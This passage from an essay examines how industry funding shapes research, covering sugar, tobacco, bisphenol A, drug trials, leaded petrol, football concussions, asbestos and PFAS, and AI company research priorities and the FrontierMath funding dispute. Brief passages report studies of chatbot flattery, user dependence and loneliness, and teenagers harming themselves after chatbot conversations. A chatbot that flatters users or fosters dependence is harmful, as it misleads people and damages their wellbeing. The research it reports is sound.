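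The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the review in 1967 without mentioning the foundation. The nutritionists singled out fat and cholesterol as the dietary causes of heart disease and played down the evidence against sugar. *The sugar industry's influence on policy* (Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio, 2018) reports that they also held studies that implicated sugar to a stricter standard than those that implicated fat.

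The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer disagree. CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018) summarizes their argument, which depends on the order of events. Hegsted's group had just finished a study, funded by the dairy industry, showing that saturated fat raised cholesterol and that sugar had little effect. The findings dismayed the dairy industry. The sugar foundation then heard about them and gave the group money to review the literature. Johns and Oppenheimer add that the American Heart Association had already told Americans to eat less saturated fat, that few experts at the time blamed sugar, and that journals didn't require authors to disclose their funding.

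Kearns and colleagues replied that Hegsted's willingness to upset the dairy industry has no bearing on whether the sugar review was biased. They also denied concluding that the review "meaningfully shaped" dietary policy. Johns and Oppenheimer pointed out that members of the team had told journalists that it helped "derail the discussion about sugar for decades". Johns and Oppenheimer have the better case on influence. A review that agreed with most experts of its day probably didn't change policy much, and nobody has shown that the nutritionists would have written a different one without the money.

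But their account doesn't clear the foundation. If the Harvard group already blamed fat, the foundation didn't need to corrupt anyone. It found qualified people with a convenient opinion and paid them to set it out at length in a leading journal, where readers had no way of knowing that it had funded the review.

*The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* reports that undisclosed sugar money went to Stare as early as 1944, and to Ancel Keys, the best-known advocate of the case against fat, that same year. So the industry knew Stare long before Hegsted's study, although at least some of the early money went to research on tooth decay. This does not show that the money changed either man's views.

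### Measuring the effect

A single sponsored study can't show how it would have turned out with different funding. Researchers therefore gather many studies of one question, sort them by who paid and compare the conclusions. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, did this for 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two trained assessors, who didn't know who had written each review or what Barnes and Bero's hypothesis was, scored its quality and helped to classify its conclusion. Barnes and Bero counted an author as affiliated with the tobacco industry if the author was known to have taken its money or taken part in activities it sponsored.

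Of the 31 reviews with an affiliated author, 29 (94 percent) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13 percent). Affiliated authors were therefore about seven times as likely to find no harm. When Barnes and Bero adjusted for quality, topic, year and whether the review was peer reviewed, affiliation was the only factor that predicted the conclusion. Their often-quoted odds ratio of 88 compares odds, so it doesn't mean that affiliated authors were 88 times as likely to find no harm. The estimate is also imprecise, with a range from 16 to 477, because only two affiliated reviews found harm.

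These reviewers drew on much the same published research, so their conclusions differed mostly because they interpreted it differently. This doesn't show that the money changed anyone's mind. The tobacco industry preferred to invite scientists who already doubted the danger, and Barnes and Bero counted reviewers as tied to the industry even if they had only taken part in its activities.

The biologists Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes made a similar count in 2005 for bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics and food-can linings that can act like the hormone oestrogen. They found 115 published animal studies of low doses. Of the 104 with government funding, 94 reported significant effects, while none of the 11 funded by chemical companies did. If company studies found effects as often as the others, the chance that all 11 would report none is far below one in a billion.

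The difference between the two groups may not have come from sponsor pressure. Vom Saal and Hughes noted that some researchers had used a strain of rat that responds weakly to oestrogen. Rochelle Tyl, who directed two of the feeding studies that critics singled out, defended them. In *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (2009), she objected that the critics hadn't distinguished studies that follow official testing guidelines from exploratory research. If companies mostly pay for the tests that regulators ask for, while government grants go to academics looking for new effects, the two groups will use different methods regardless of anyone's motives. Academics may also find it easier to publish an effect than the absence of one, which would inflate the share of government-funded studies reporting an effect. Vom Saal and Hughes's count is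 good evidence that findings are correlated with funding, but weak evidence about which group was right.

Medicine has the best measurements of this effect, because most trials declare who paid for them and many test similar treatments in similar ways, so reviewers can pool them. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, brought together 75 papers that had each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that those papers covered more than 8,000 trials. The 2017 edition of Cochrane's review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, found that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that a treatment worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a conclusion that favoured it. If 50 of every 100 independent trials found that a drug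 worked, about 63 of every 100 sponsored trials would.

The sponsored studies were no worse on most of the usual checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments and whether they lost track of any. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often, so some of the bias towards the sponsor arose when researchers wrote up their findings. Cochrane's reviewers concluded that standard checks for bias can't explain the difference between sponsored and other studies.

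They also wrote that sponsorship "leads to" favourable results, but a comparison of this kind can't show that, because companies might run more trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work. The review provides little evidence about hidden dangers. Only four of the papers compared findings on harm, and the margin of error was so wide that sponsored studies could have been much more or much less favourable than others.

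A newer count suggests that the share of industry money also matters. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry sponsors. The results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded only by industry and in 80 percent of those with mixed funding. The comparison includes no trials without industry money. Journals and doctors also tend to cite trials of treatments that work, so a sample of highly cited trials will contain many successes.

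### Two models of how funding misleads

These counts can't show whether sponsors change what scientists find or only choose among scientists. Two teams of philosophers built simple mathematical models to see how much effect choosing alone can have.

"Experimentation by Industrial Selection", a 2017 paper by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, models a community of scientists trying to work out which of two treatments is better. Each scientist runs experiments, reports the results honestly and updates their beliefs on everyone's results. Their methods differ, and some happen to make a company's treatment look better than it is. The company funds the scientists who already use those methods, without changing anyone's methods. The funded scientists can then run more experiments, so their results make up more of what everyone else reads. Because universities tend to hire productive people, the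 favoured methods can also spread to the next generation. The whole community can end up preferring the worse treatment even though every scientist reports honestly.

Holman and Bruner had in mind the drugs that doctors gave heart patients in the 1980s to suppress irregular heartbeats, on the reasonable assumption that this would prevent sudden death. Companies supported researchers who judged the drugs by their effect on heartbeat. A large trial that counted deaths later found that some of the drugs were killing patients. The model only works if scientists use different methods, because otherwise a company has nothing to select between. It also suggests that punishing misconduct will do little, since there may be none. Project 226, as Johns and Oppenheimer describe it, is close to a pure example of this kind of selection.

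"How to Beat Science and Influence People" (2020), by James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Bruner, models a company that influences what policymakers read. Scientists again test a product and share their results with one another. Policymakers don't run experiments and instead hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on real studies but only those that happened to favour the company. The scientists see all the evidence and usually reach the truth, while the policymakers, who don't know that someone has filtered what they see, can become confident of the opposite.

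The propagandist depends on small studies because they are more likely to make a harmful product look safe by chance. Suppose each trial compares someone who uses a product with a similar person who doesn't, and records who falls ill first. The user would fall ill first in about half the trials if the product were harmless, but this one is harmful and the figure is 60 percent. In a study of 10 trials, there is still about a 17 percent chance that the user falls ill first in fewer than half of them. In a study of 100 trials, the chance is about 1.7 percent.

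| How a company divides 600 trials | Chance that one study misleads | Misleading studies to expect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 studies of 10 trials | 17% | About 10 |
| 6 studies of 100 trials | 1.7% | About 0.1 |

The company pays for the same number of trials whether it runs small studies or large ones, but it can expect about ten small studies that it can truthfully quote and will most likely have no large ones. On average, those ten studies show harm in only 36 of their 100 trials, so a regulator who read nothing else would think the product protected people. One or two independent scientists wouldn't help much. If each had run a typical study of 10 trials and seen harm in six, the regulator would need about fifteen such studies before the combined total showed harm in more than half of the trials.

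A regulator could protect itself by consulting more independent scientists, and a public funder could help by paying for a few large studies instead of many small ones. The danger is greatest when the real effect is small, as with passive smoking, because chance then produces more misleading results. A large European study in 1998 estimated that non-smokers married to smokers had a 16 percent higher risk of lung cancer, which is serious across a whole population but easy for a small study to miss. Most real policymakers are less gullible than those in the model because they know that a company has an interest, but they can discount for that interest only if they know which studies the company paid for or promoted.

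### Industry ties in research on technology

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), which O'Connor also helped to write, is the most detailed count so far of industry ties in research on social media. It covers 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four of their sister journals. The researchers checked whether any of the 1,210 authors had worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X within the period for which each journal requires disclosure. They found such a tie for 49 percent of the articles, but only 20 percent of the articles revealed one. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a tie.

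Only 21 percent of the authors had any tie, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79 percent of the years of support. But the people with ties were the influential ones. Authors with six or more articles in these journals almost always had ties. So did a third of the academic editors, and no article disclosed an editor's tie. The articles with ties got about twice as much attention, including from the press and policymakers.

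The study estimated that only about one article in five was free of industry ties among its authors, editors and reviewers, but this figure is less certain than its other findings. Journals rarely name reviewers, so the researchers assumed that anonymous ones had ties as often as 82 who had agreed to be named. They also defined ties broadly, counting an article if one co-author had a past Google grant, even if the article was about Twitter. But public records omit much of the industry funding. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that only 14 percent of the years of company funding appeared in published declarations or award lists.

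They measured ties and topics but not the funding effect, because they didn't test whether articles with ties reached more favourable findings. They also can't tell whether companies seek out prominent scientists or company support helps make scientists prominent. In Holman and Bruner's model, both happen.

### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over undisclosed funding in frontier AI concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. Epoch announced the test in November 2024 and kept the problems private. Existing models solved under 2 percent of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced a model called o3 and reported a score of about 25 percent. Epoch added a line to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support only after that announcement.

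In January 2025 an anonymous post online pointed out that many of the mathematicians hadn't known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and Besiroglu wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. It had agreed only verbally not to train its models on them, and Epoch was holding back a separate set of problems to check the results.

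When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 percent. This doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, because the public model was different from the one OpenAI tested in December, the earlier model had more computing time, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. But readers who saw the December score didn't know that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the answers. The same score would have deserved more trust if Epoch had disclosed the funding in November.

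### The missing measurement for AI safety

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the funding effect in frontier AI safety research, and making one would be hard. Cochrane could draw on thousands of trials that tested similar treatments in similar ways. AI safety researchers use many different tests, often on models that companies replace within months. Measuring the effect also requires independent studies for comparison. AI companies decide how much access outsiders get to their models and data, so even a researcher who takes no company money may need a company's cooperation.

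It is also less clear which results would suit an AI sponsor. A drug company wants its drug to work and have few side effects. An AI company may want its model to be found safe, but a finding that the model is powerful enough to be dangerous can also impress investors and customers. Anyone counting favourable results would have to decide in advance which findings help the company, and would probably need to count findings about safety and ability separately.

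A narrower comparison might be feasible, using the system cards that AI companies publish with each major model to describe its tests, abilities and known faults. Publicly funded independent testers could run the same tests on the same model and publish every result. If the companies' figures were consistently more reassuring than the testers', that would be the first real evidence of a funding effect in this field. The comparison would still miss any test that a company ran but did not report.

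## Deciding which hazards are studied

A company can also influence the evidence through question selection, by choosing which hazards its funded researchers study, whatever they then find. Reviewers can detect the funding effect by comparing sponsored studies with independent ones, but question selection is harder to detect because every study may be sound even though nobody has done the important one.

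*Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* describes research chairs that two Canadian universities announced in November 2018, a month after Canada legalized cannabis, with sponsorship from cannabis companies. Their topics included medical uses, the genetics of plants suited to cold climates, ways of making the drug's compounds in a laboratory, and whether cannabis could help with opioid overdoses. All are worth studying, but none is a harm that cannabis might cause. Research sponsored by food companies shows a similar pattern. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, Fabbri and colleagues found that 40 percent of the industry-sponsored projects they examined concerned lack of exercise, and 10 percent concerned highly processed food.

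The cigarette makers' research council did this on a much larger scale. In 1986 it boasted of having spent more than $130 million on independent research, which had produced nearly 2,600 papers. But most of its money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, according to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020). Lawyers usually decided what to fund, and they turned down proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. They preferred to fund research on the basic biology of cancer or on other possible causes, such as keeping pet birds. The grants were also useful in court. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools the council had supported.

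No research budget covers every question, so a gap alone is weak evidence that a company is avoiding a hazard. The gap is more suspicious if outsiders have already raised the missing question and the company funds so much of the field, or controls so much of the data, that nobody else can easily answer it.

### Leaded petrol

For decades, the lead industry paid for nearly all the research on the dangers of lead. In 1921 General Motors found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Workers at the three plants that made it soon began to hallucinate and die. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, counts 13 to 15 known deaths and more than 300 men who became psychotic. Herbert Needleman was a doctor whose later research on lead in children made him part of the dispute he describes.

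The makers suspended sales in May 1925, and US Surgeon General Hugh Cumming called a conference for May 20. Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* takes its title from an Ethyl Corporation spokesman's description of the additive at the conference. Everyone agreed that the factory deaths had to stop, and Ethyl, which owned the patents, promised to prevent them. Nobody knew what exhaust fumes might do to the public. Yandell Henderson of Yale, Alice Hamilton of Harvard and others warned of the danger, but they had little evidence. Most of the data came from the industry or from government studies it had sponsored.

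Robert Kehoe, a young doctor at the University of Cincinnati, used this lack of evidence to defend the product. General Motors had hired him the year before to investigate the factories. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, quotes his speech from the conference proceedings. Kehoe promised that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol "from that moment" if anyone showed it was an actual hazard. Until then, he argued, nobody should discard such a useful product "on the basis of opinion". The medical director of a New York hospital suggested the opposite rule, that a suspect fuel should stay off the market until someone had conclusively shown it was not poisonous.

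Kehoe's rule makes the public bear the risk while the evidence is incomplete, even though it sounds like scientific caution. Alan Loeb, whose history of the rule Nriagu draws on, pointed out that Ethyl did well either way. If lead turned out to be harmless, the company had been right to sell it, and if it turned out to be harmful, the public would bear the harm during the long time it took to prove so. The rule also gave a lot of power to whoever chose the studies, because critics needed studies to meet the burden of proof.

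The conference asked for a committee of seven experts, paid entirely from public funds. In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, but it warned that wider use might lead to chronic diseases "of a less obvious character" and urged that the investigation continue. Kehoe advised that industry should pay for any further studies, and the Public Health Service agreed, leaving the question of chronic disease to the companies with the most to lose from the answer.

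The industry built Kehoe a laboratory in Cincinnati and paid all of his salary except one dollar a year, which came from the university. Needleman writes that virtually all the money for lead research over the next fifty years came from industry, and most of it went to Kehoe. Kehoe defined lead poisoning as an illness that a doctor could diagnose. In 1966 he told a Senate subcommittee that nobody had found it in young children with less than 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood. By that definition, a child who was a little slower at school because of lead was not poisoned, so researchers had little reason to look for such children.

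Kehoe's work also had a plain scientific flaw, because the people he used for comparison had been exposed to lead. He found lead in workers who didn't handle the additive and concluded that it was a normal part of the human body, but they worked in the same plant as those who did. When critics objected, he went to a village in Mexico and found lead there too, but the villagers ate from dishes that contained lead. Kehoe may well have believed his conclusion, because lead from the air and from chemicals contaminated nearly every laboratory at the time, including his.

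Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, discovered the contamination while measuring the age of the Earth. He built an ultra-clean laboratory and compared modern samples with old ones, including Greenland ice and ancient mummies. In a 1965 paper he estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors and, according to Caltech, wrote that the average resident was suffering "severe chronic lead insult". Patterson argued that Kehoe had confused typical levels with natural ones. Kehoe, one of the paper's reviewers, recommended publishing it so that Patterson would display his faults.

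Patterson said in a 1992 letter to Needleman that people from Ethyl had then visited him and offered research money in the hope of favourable results. He said he refused, and that afterwards he lost a long-standing contract with the Public Health Service and another with the American Petroleum Institute, and some of his university's trustees tried to get him fired. The order of events suggests that Ethyl was behind the losses but doesn't prove it.

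When one industry has paid for a field's research, its scientists are also the obvious experts to consult. In 1970 the new US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) commissioned a report on airborne lead from the National Research Council. According to Needleman, no member of the committee had worked on airborne lead, and the staff passed over Patterson and three other scientists who were worried about it. Employees of DuPont and Ethyl served as consultants, and the committee had industry scientists draft parts of the report. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, the EPA did not rely on the report, partly because of these ties, but the lead industry used it in its publicity.

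Needleman and his colleagues looked for the milder harm that Kehoe's definition left out. In *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children* (1979), they compared 58 children with high levels of lead in their teeth with 100 who had low levels. The children with more lead did worse on tests of intelligence, speech processing, and attention. None of 39 other variables explained the difference. In 1991 two psychologists who had worked as expert witnesses for lead companies accused Needleman of misconduct. Investigators found errors in his work but no misconduct. Later studies found effects at even lower levels of lead.

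Researchers could have tried a cruder version of this study in the 1930s, since intelligence tests and ways of measuring lead already existed. A small Boston study in 1943 found that children who recovered from lead poisoning often did badly at school. Nobody can say how much sooner an independent funder would have followed this up, but the 1926 committee had asked for this kind of work.

Health research was only part of the reason the United States stopped using leaded petrol. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* explains that new cars needed catalytic converters from 1975 to clean their exhaust, and that lead ruins the converters. By then the country had been burning leaded petrol for half a century. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* reports that the average lead level in American children's blood fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre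 in 1978 to 3.6 in the 1990s, and that every country has now removed lead from petrol for cars.

### The National Football League

In 1994 the National Football League, which runs professional American football, set up a committee to study concussion. Its chairman, Elliot Pellman, was a team doctor who specialized in joint disease. From 2003 the committee published a series of papers in the journal *Neurosurgery*, mostly about active players, on topics such as how concussions happened and how soon players recovered. The most serious danger was chronic traumatic encephalopathy (CTE), a brain disease that appears years after a player retires and that doctors can confirm only after death. Studies of active players will hardly ever find it. In 2005 the pathologist Bennet Omalu described CTE in the brain of a former player, Mike Webster, and members of the committee asked the journal to retract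 his paper.

The *New York Times* reported in 2016 that the league's research committee had left more than 100 diagnosed concussions out of its data. Including them would have made the papers more accurate, but readers would still have learned little about retired players.

In 2012 the National Football League promised $30 million for brain research through the foundation that supports the US National Institutes of Health. When the institutes chose a team led by Robert Stern of Boston University for a $16 million study of how to detect the brain disease CTE in living people, the league objected that Stern was biased because he had criticized its legal settlement with former players. Democratic staff of a House of Representatives committee concluded in 2016 that the league had improperly tried to influence the choice, which the league denied. The institutes paid for the study themselves, and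 the partnership ended in 2017 with more than half of the $30 million unspent. Channeling the money through a respected public body gave researchers little protection, because the league could still withhold it from a study it disliked.

### What AI companies publish

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, tested whether AI companies leave out important questions. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation", then had a language model check the matches. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 with company authors and 795 with university authors. A language model then sorted these papers into eight categories,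 including testing, privacy and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend).

Company research was concentrated in testing and alignment, which mostly happen before a model's release. Companies paid much less attention to how products affect people in use, and university researchers did more of the influential work on bias. In a separate keyword search, Strauss and colleagues looked for high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These appeared in 4 percent of all the companies' generative AI papers and 6 percent of the universities'. That is a small gap, and it varies a lot by subject when their counts are divided by each group's total output:

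| Papers per 1,000 on generative AI | Universities | Companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical settings | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Invented facts and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictiveness | 4 | 4 |

Companies published about twice as often as universities on invented facts and coding errors, which directly annoy paying customers. They published about a third as often on misinformation, which mostly harms other people. This pattern fits the idea that commercial interest shaped the choice of questions, but there are other explanations. Universities have medical schools, and only about a quarter of the papers on medical settings were about safety. The two groups neglected persuasion and addictiveness about equally, even though universities have no chatbot to sell. Strauss and colleagues found no paper in either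 group on addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots.

Sorting papers by title and abstract also missed some relevant work. Several papers on chatbot flattery ended up under alignment, and the count excluded system cards. In March 2025, the last month the count covers, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a trial in which about 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The trial shows that OpenAI was willing to study such harms.

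But companies still control the data on what millions of users ask and how models reply, and only they can see it. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers access, with privacy protections. They work for a project that campaigns for more disclosure by AI companies, so their position is expected, but their point about access is sound. Medical researchers, by contrast, can test a drug on their own patients without the manufacturer's permission.

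### Company money in universities

Company money can also influence which questions university researchers choose. Abdalla and Abdalla compared large technology companies with cigarette makers, and checked the websites and CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52 percent) had received grants or awards from at least one of 14 technology companies. Among those who had written on the ethics of AI, the share was 58 percent, or 97 percent (32 of 33) if past jobs and student funding also count.

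Company money was common, but these figures don't show that companies targeted their critics. Among professors who worked on any kind of AI, the share with direct funding was also 58 percent. The researchers could not establish the funding of another 118 professors, and if none of them had company funding, the overall share would be 29 percent instead of 52.

Abdalla and Abdalla think that industry funding matters even if nobody means to influence anyone, because academics who need grants will propose what they expect a funder to like. They do not claim to have shown intent, since no lawsuit has forced technology companies to release internal files as tobacco companies had to. They also acknowledge that technology has brought much more benefit than cigarettes, and that its harms are harder to attribute. They chose the comparison partly for the disgust it provokes, because computer scientists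 had told them that peer review was protection enough. The comparison is a good answer to that complacency, since medical journals also had peer review. But a reader's disgust at tobacco is not evidence that technology grants have had the same effect.

A larger study suggests that companies fund a minority of AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10 percent acknowledged money from large technology companies, compared with 51 percent from public or non-profit bodies. That is far from Kehoe's near-monopoly, though acknowledgements miss some company support, including many papers that companies' own staff write. Twelve percent of the company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of those with other funding and 2 percent of those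 with none. The study measured citations and broad fields, so it cannot show whether company money moved researchers away from particular hazards.

### Research into catastrophic danger

AI companies differ most from the older industries in funding research that assumes their product could be extremely dangerous. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on how to control AI systems smarter than humans. The tobacco industry's lawyers refused to fund the equivalent, research by scientists who accepted that cigarettes kill. A company trying to reassure its customers would be unlikely to fund research on extinction.

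Strauss and colleagues are more critical, arguing that commercial motives and a preoccupation with existential risk have drawn attention away from harms that are already happening. A study of teenagers who harmed themselves after talking to a chatbot might help someone sue over a current product, but research on a future model's dangers is unlikely to. Alignment research also makes models more useful and so easier to sell.

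But a company's researchers may sincerely think that a small chance of extinction matters more than the harms of current chatbots. They would then choose much the same topics, so the balance of topics is not enough to tell these motives apart. The company's response to proposals for research on everyday harms would be better evidence, especially if it refused to give data to qualified outsiders or cited its work on extinction as a reason they need not study those harms.

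### Funding at arm's length

Car pollution led to one of the best-known attempts to let an industry pay for research without choosing the questions. The Health Effects Institute in Boston began work in 1980, and the EPA and carmakers each pay about half of its core budget. Sponsors can suggest priorities but cannot veto a study. A committee of outside scientists chooses the projects, and a second committee, which has no part in choosing them, reviews the results. The institute publishes all of its findings.

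The arrangement proved useful in a dispute over soot. In 1997 the EPA set limits on fine particles in the air, relying heavily on two studies that had linked them to early deaths. Industry critics attacked the studies, and the institute paid an independent team to reanalyse the original data. In 2000 the team, which carmakers had helped to fund, largely confirmed the findings, supporting limits that much of industry had opposed.

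In November 2026 OpenAI committed $2 million to a research network on children and AI, on terms that share some of these protections. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, research teams will control their own conclusions, and negative or inconclusive findings will be published. Both promises guard against the funding effect. A charter sets out a research programme, but the announcement does not specify who will choose the studies. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* notes that it also omits a timetable, the names of the research teams and how the money will be divided. OpenAI's contribution will fund tools for measuring risks and benefits. Good tools would let other researchers pursue questions that OpenAI had not thought of, but a harm that the tools don't measure could easily go unnoticed.

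The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, chose a narrower subject for its AI Safety Fund, whose main purpose was to develop better tests for dangerous abilities in the most capable models. The fund began that October with more than $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropists. The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, was to run it, with advice from a committee that included independent experts and company staff. Outsiders therefore had a say in which projects received money, but the companies had already decided which kind of hazard the projects would address.

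An AI version of the Health Effects Institute would need access to company records as well as an independent committee. Scientists can measure soot in city air without a carmaker's help, but they would often need a chatbot maker's records to find out whether its product makes lonely teenagers lonelier. OpenAI's announcement does not mention access to those records.

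## Withholding what the company knows

A company that controls its own records can suppress findings of harm by keeping them from the public or from regulators. Unlike manufactured doubt, suppression needs no advertisements or friendly scientists, and while it works, nobody outside the company knows there is anything to argue about.

To outsiders, suppression can look like trade secrecy or deliberate ignorance. Trade secrecy protects information that rivals could use, such as a recipe or a model's code. It is legal and often reasonable, but it is a poor excuse for hiding harm, because a company can usually disclose a danger without disclosing the secret. A chemical maker can report that its product enlarges rats' livers without explaining how it makes the product. Deliberate ignorance means not running a test for fear of the result. The company then has no finding to hide, and investigators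 can at most find a record in its files of the decision not to test.

### Asbestos

Asbestos is a mineral fibre that manufacturers put into insulation, cement pipes and brake linings. Its dust causes lung cancer, mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining around the lungs) and a scarring of the lungs that doctors named asbestosis in 1927. Common Dreams (2024), reprinting a 1978 news article, quotes letters between Sumner Simpson, president of the manufacturer Raybestos, and a trade magazine called *Asbestos*. In 1935 its editor asked if she could print an article on asbestosis, which researchers in England had already studied. "Always you have requested that for certain obvious reasons we publish nothing," she wrote, adding that the magazine had respected his wishes. Five days later Simpson told Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at the asbestos company Johns-Manville, that "the less said about asbestos"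 the better.

The magazine could not keep asbestosis secret by not writing about it, because the English research was in print. But the companies had much more control over research they paid for. Johns-Manville and several other companies funded animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State. In 1943 the laboratory's head, Leroy Gardner, told Brown that the results gave "suggestive but not conclusive" evidence of a link between asbestos dust and cancer, and asked to repeat the experiments. In 1946 he told Johns-Manville that doctors had reported 23 people with both asbestosis and lung cancer, and asked to see the company's x-rays of its workers. According to Alameda County Superior Court's *Order re Met Life's Motion for Judgment and [Proposed] Statement of Decision* (2008), there is no evidence that either request was granted before he died that year.

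In the autumn of 1948 the laboratory sent its report on the experiments to the companies for comment. Keasbey & Mattison (1948), another asbestos manufacturer, wrote to Brown that the report was confidential and "the property of those who advanced the funds". The company called the experiments on tumours inconclusive and asked for the whole paragraph on them to be deleted. Gardner had also thought the evidence inconclusive, so the companies were not hiding proof, but he had wanted to settle the question with more experiments. Without the paragraph on tumours, readers would not have known that anyone had seen them and would have had no reason to look for them.

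Lilienfeld (1991) concluded in *The silence* that the asbestos industry and many of its insurers systematically developed evidence that asbestos causes cancer and then suppressed it. He wrote that the delay in warning people left millions of workers exposed.

Johns-Manville also kept its workers' own diagnoses from them. The Alameda County case concerned Henry Plooy, who worked at the company's plant in Stockton, California, from 1959 to 1963 and was dying of mesothelioma. The judge found that Johns-Manville had known about asbestosis by 1935 and had a policy of not warning its workers. In 1949 the company's doctor, Kenneth Smith, classified x-rays of 708 Canadian workers and found only four with essentially healthy lungs. When he published the study six years later, he reported that 649 of the 708 had normal x-rays. Part of the difference may be innocent, because his internal scheme also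 treated slight shadows at the roots of the lungs as normal. The judge inferred that he had also counted men with very early signs of scarring as normal.

In the late 1950s Smith told other company doctors to clip handwritten notes to suspicious x-rays and destroy the notes after a meeting, "so that we will have nothing in our records". A 1963 memo listed 71 workers whom doctors had diagnosed with dust disease. The company had not told 25 of them, and some may still have been working in the dust. The writer accepted that, on moral grounds, the company should tell them, but worried about "an undesirable panic or near panic".

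The judge's decision was only a proposed one. Johns-Manville had gone bankrupt and was not a party to the case, so it was not there to defend itself. The defendant was its insurer, Metropolitan Life, which the judge held responsible for helping Johns-Manville deceive people. But the insurer had good reason to dispute that any deception took place, and the judge relied mostly on Johns-Manville's own memos.

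### PFAS chemicals

PFAS are a large family of chemicals that repel oil and water and hardly break down in the environment. DuPont used one of them, known as C8 or PFOA, to make Teflon. DuPont and 3M, the maker of Scotchgard fabric treatment, produced most of the PFAS sold in the United States.

Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023), in *The Devil they Knew*, read 39 company documents dated 1961 to 2006, which the lawyer Robert Bilott had obtained by suing DuPont. They sorted what the companies did into six known ways of influencing science, and searched the medical literature to see when the same dangers became public. They found that the companies relied mainly on suppression, and summed up the case as "the production of silence" more than the manufacture of doubt. Much of the evidence is in the contrast between what the companies' staff found and what they told others:

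| What the companies had found | What they wrote afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| 1979: two dogs died two days after a single dose of a salt of C8 | 1980: a memo shared by the companies compared its toxicity to that of table salt |
| 1980–81: of eight babies born to exposed DuPont workers, two had eye or facial defects | 1981: DuPont told employees that it knew of no evidence of birth defects caused by C8 at the company |
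| 1990: a DuPont laboratory linked C8 to testicular tumours in rats | 1991: a draft press release stated that C8 had no known ill effects in humans at the levels detected |

The right-hand column is carefully worded because two cases among eight births cannot prove a cause, and a tumour in a rat does not establish the same effect in humans. But DuPont moved women away from C8 and presented the move as a precaution, without telling them about the babies. A pregnant worker deciding whether to keep her job would have wanted to know about them, even though the evidence fell short of proof.

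DuPont's staff also made choices closer to deliberate ignorance. In 1978 a company doctor, Y. L. Power, found borderline raised liver readings in 60 percent of 31 workers exposed to C8. He was "disturbed" but noted that the sample was too small to be statistically valid, and the company did not follow up with a larger study. A later check found raised liver enzymes nearly four times as often in exposed workers as in others. The company had the tests redone at two laboratories that defined "normal" differently, chose the wider range, and concluded that there was no conclusive evidence of a health problem.

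Gaber and colleagues may have overstated how long the public went uninformed. They write that the industry knew C8 was toxic by 1970, forty years before public health researchers did, but elsewhere they put the gap at 21 years or more. Their literature search also found published animal studies from the 1980s that reported liver damage and tumours, and 3M's own medical director reported in 1980 that workers had raised levels of these chemicals in their blood. The documents come from a lawyer who was building a case against DuPont, so they are unlikely to be a fair sample of its files. Even so, the companies' own documents describe the birth defects and the dog deaths, and neither company published these findings when it learned of them.

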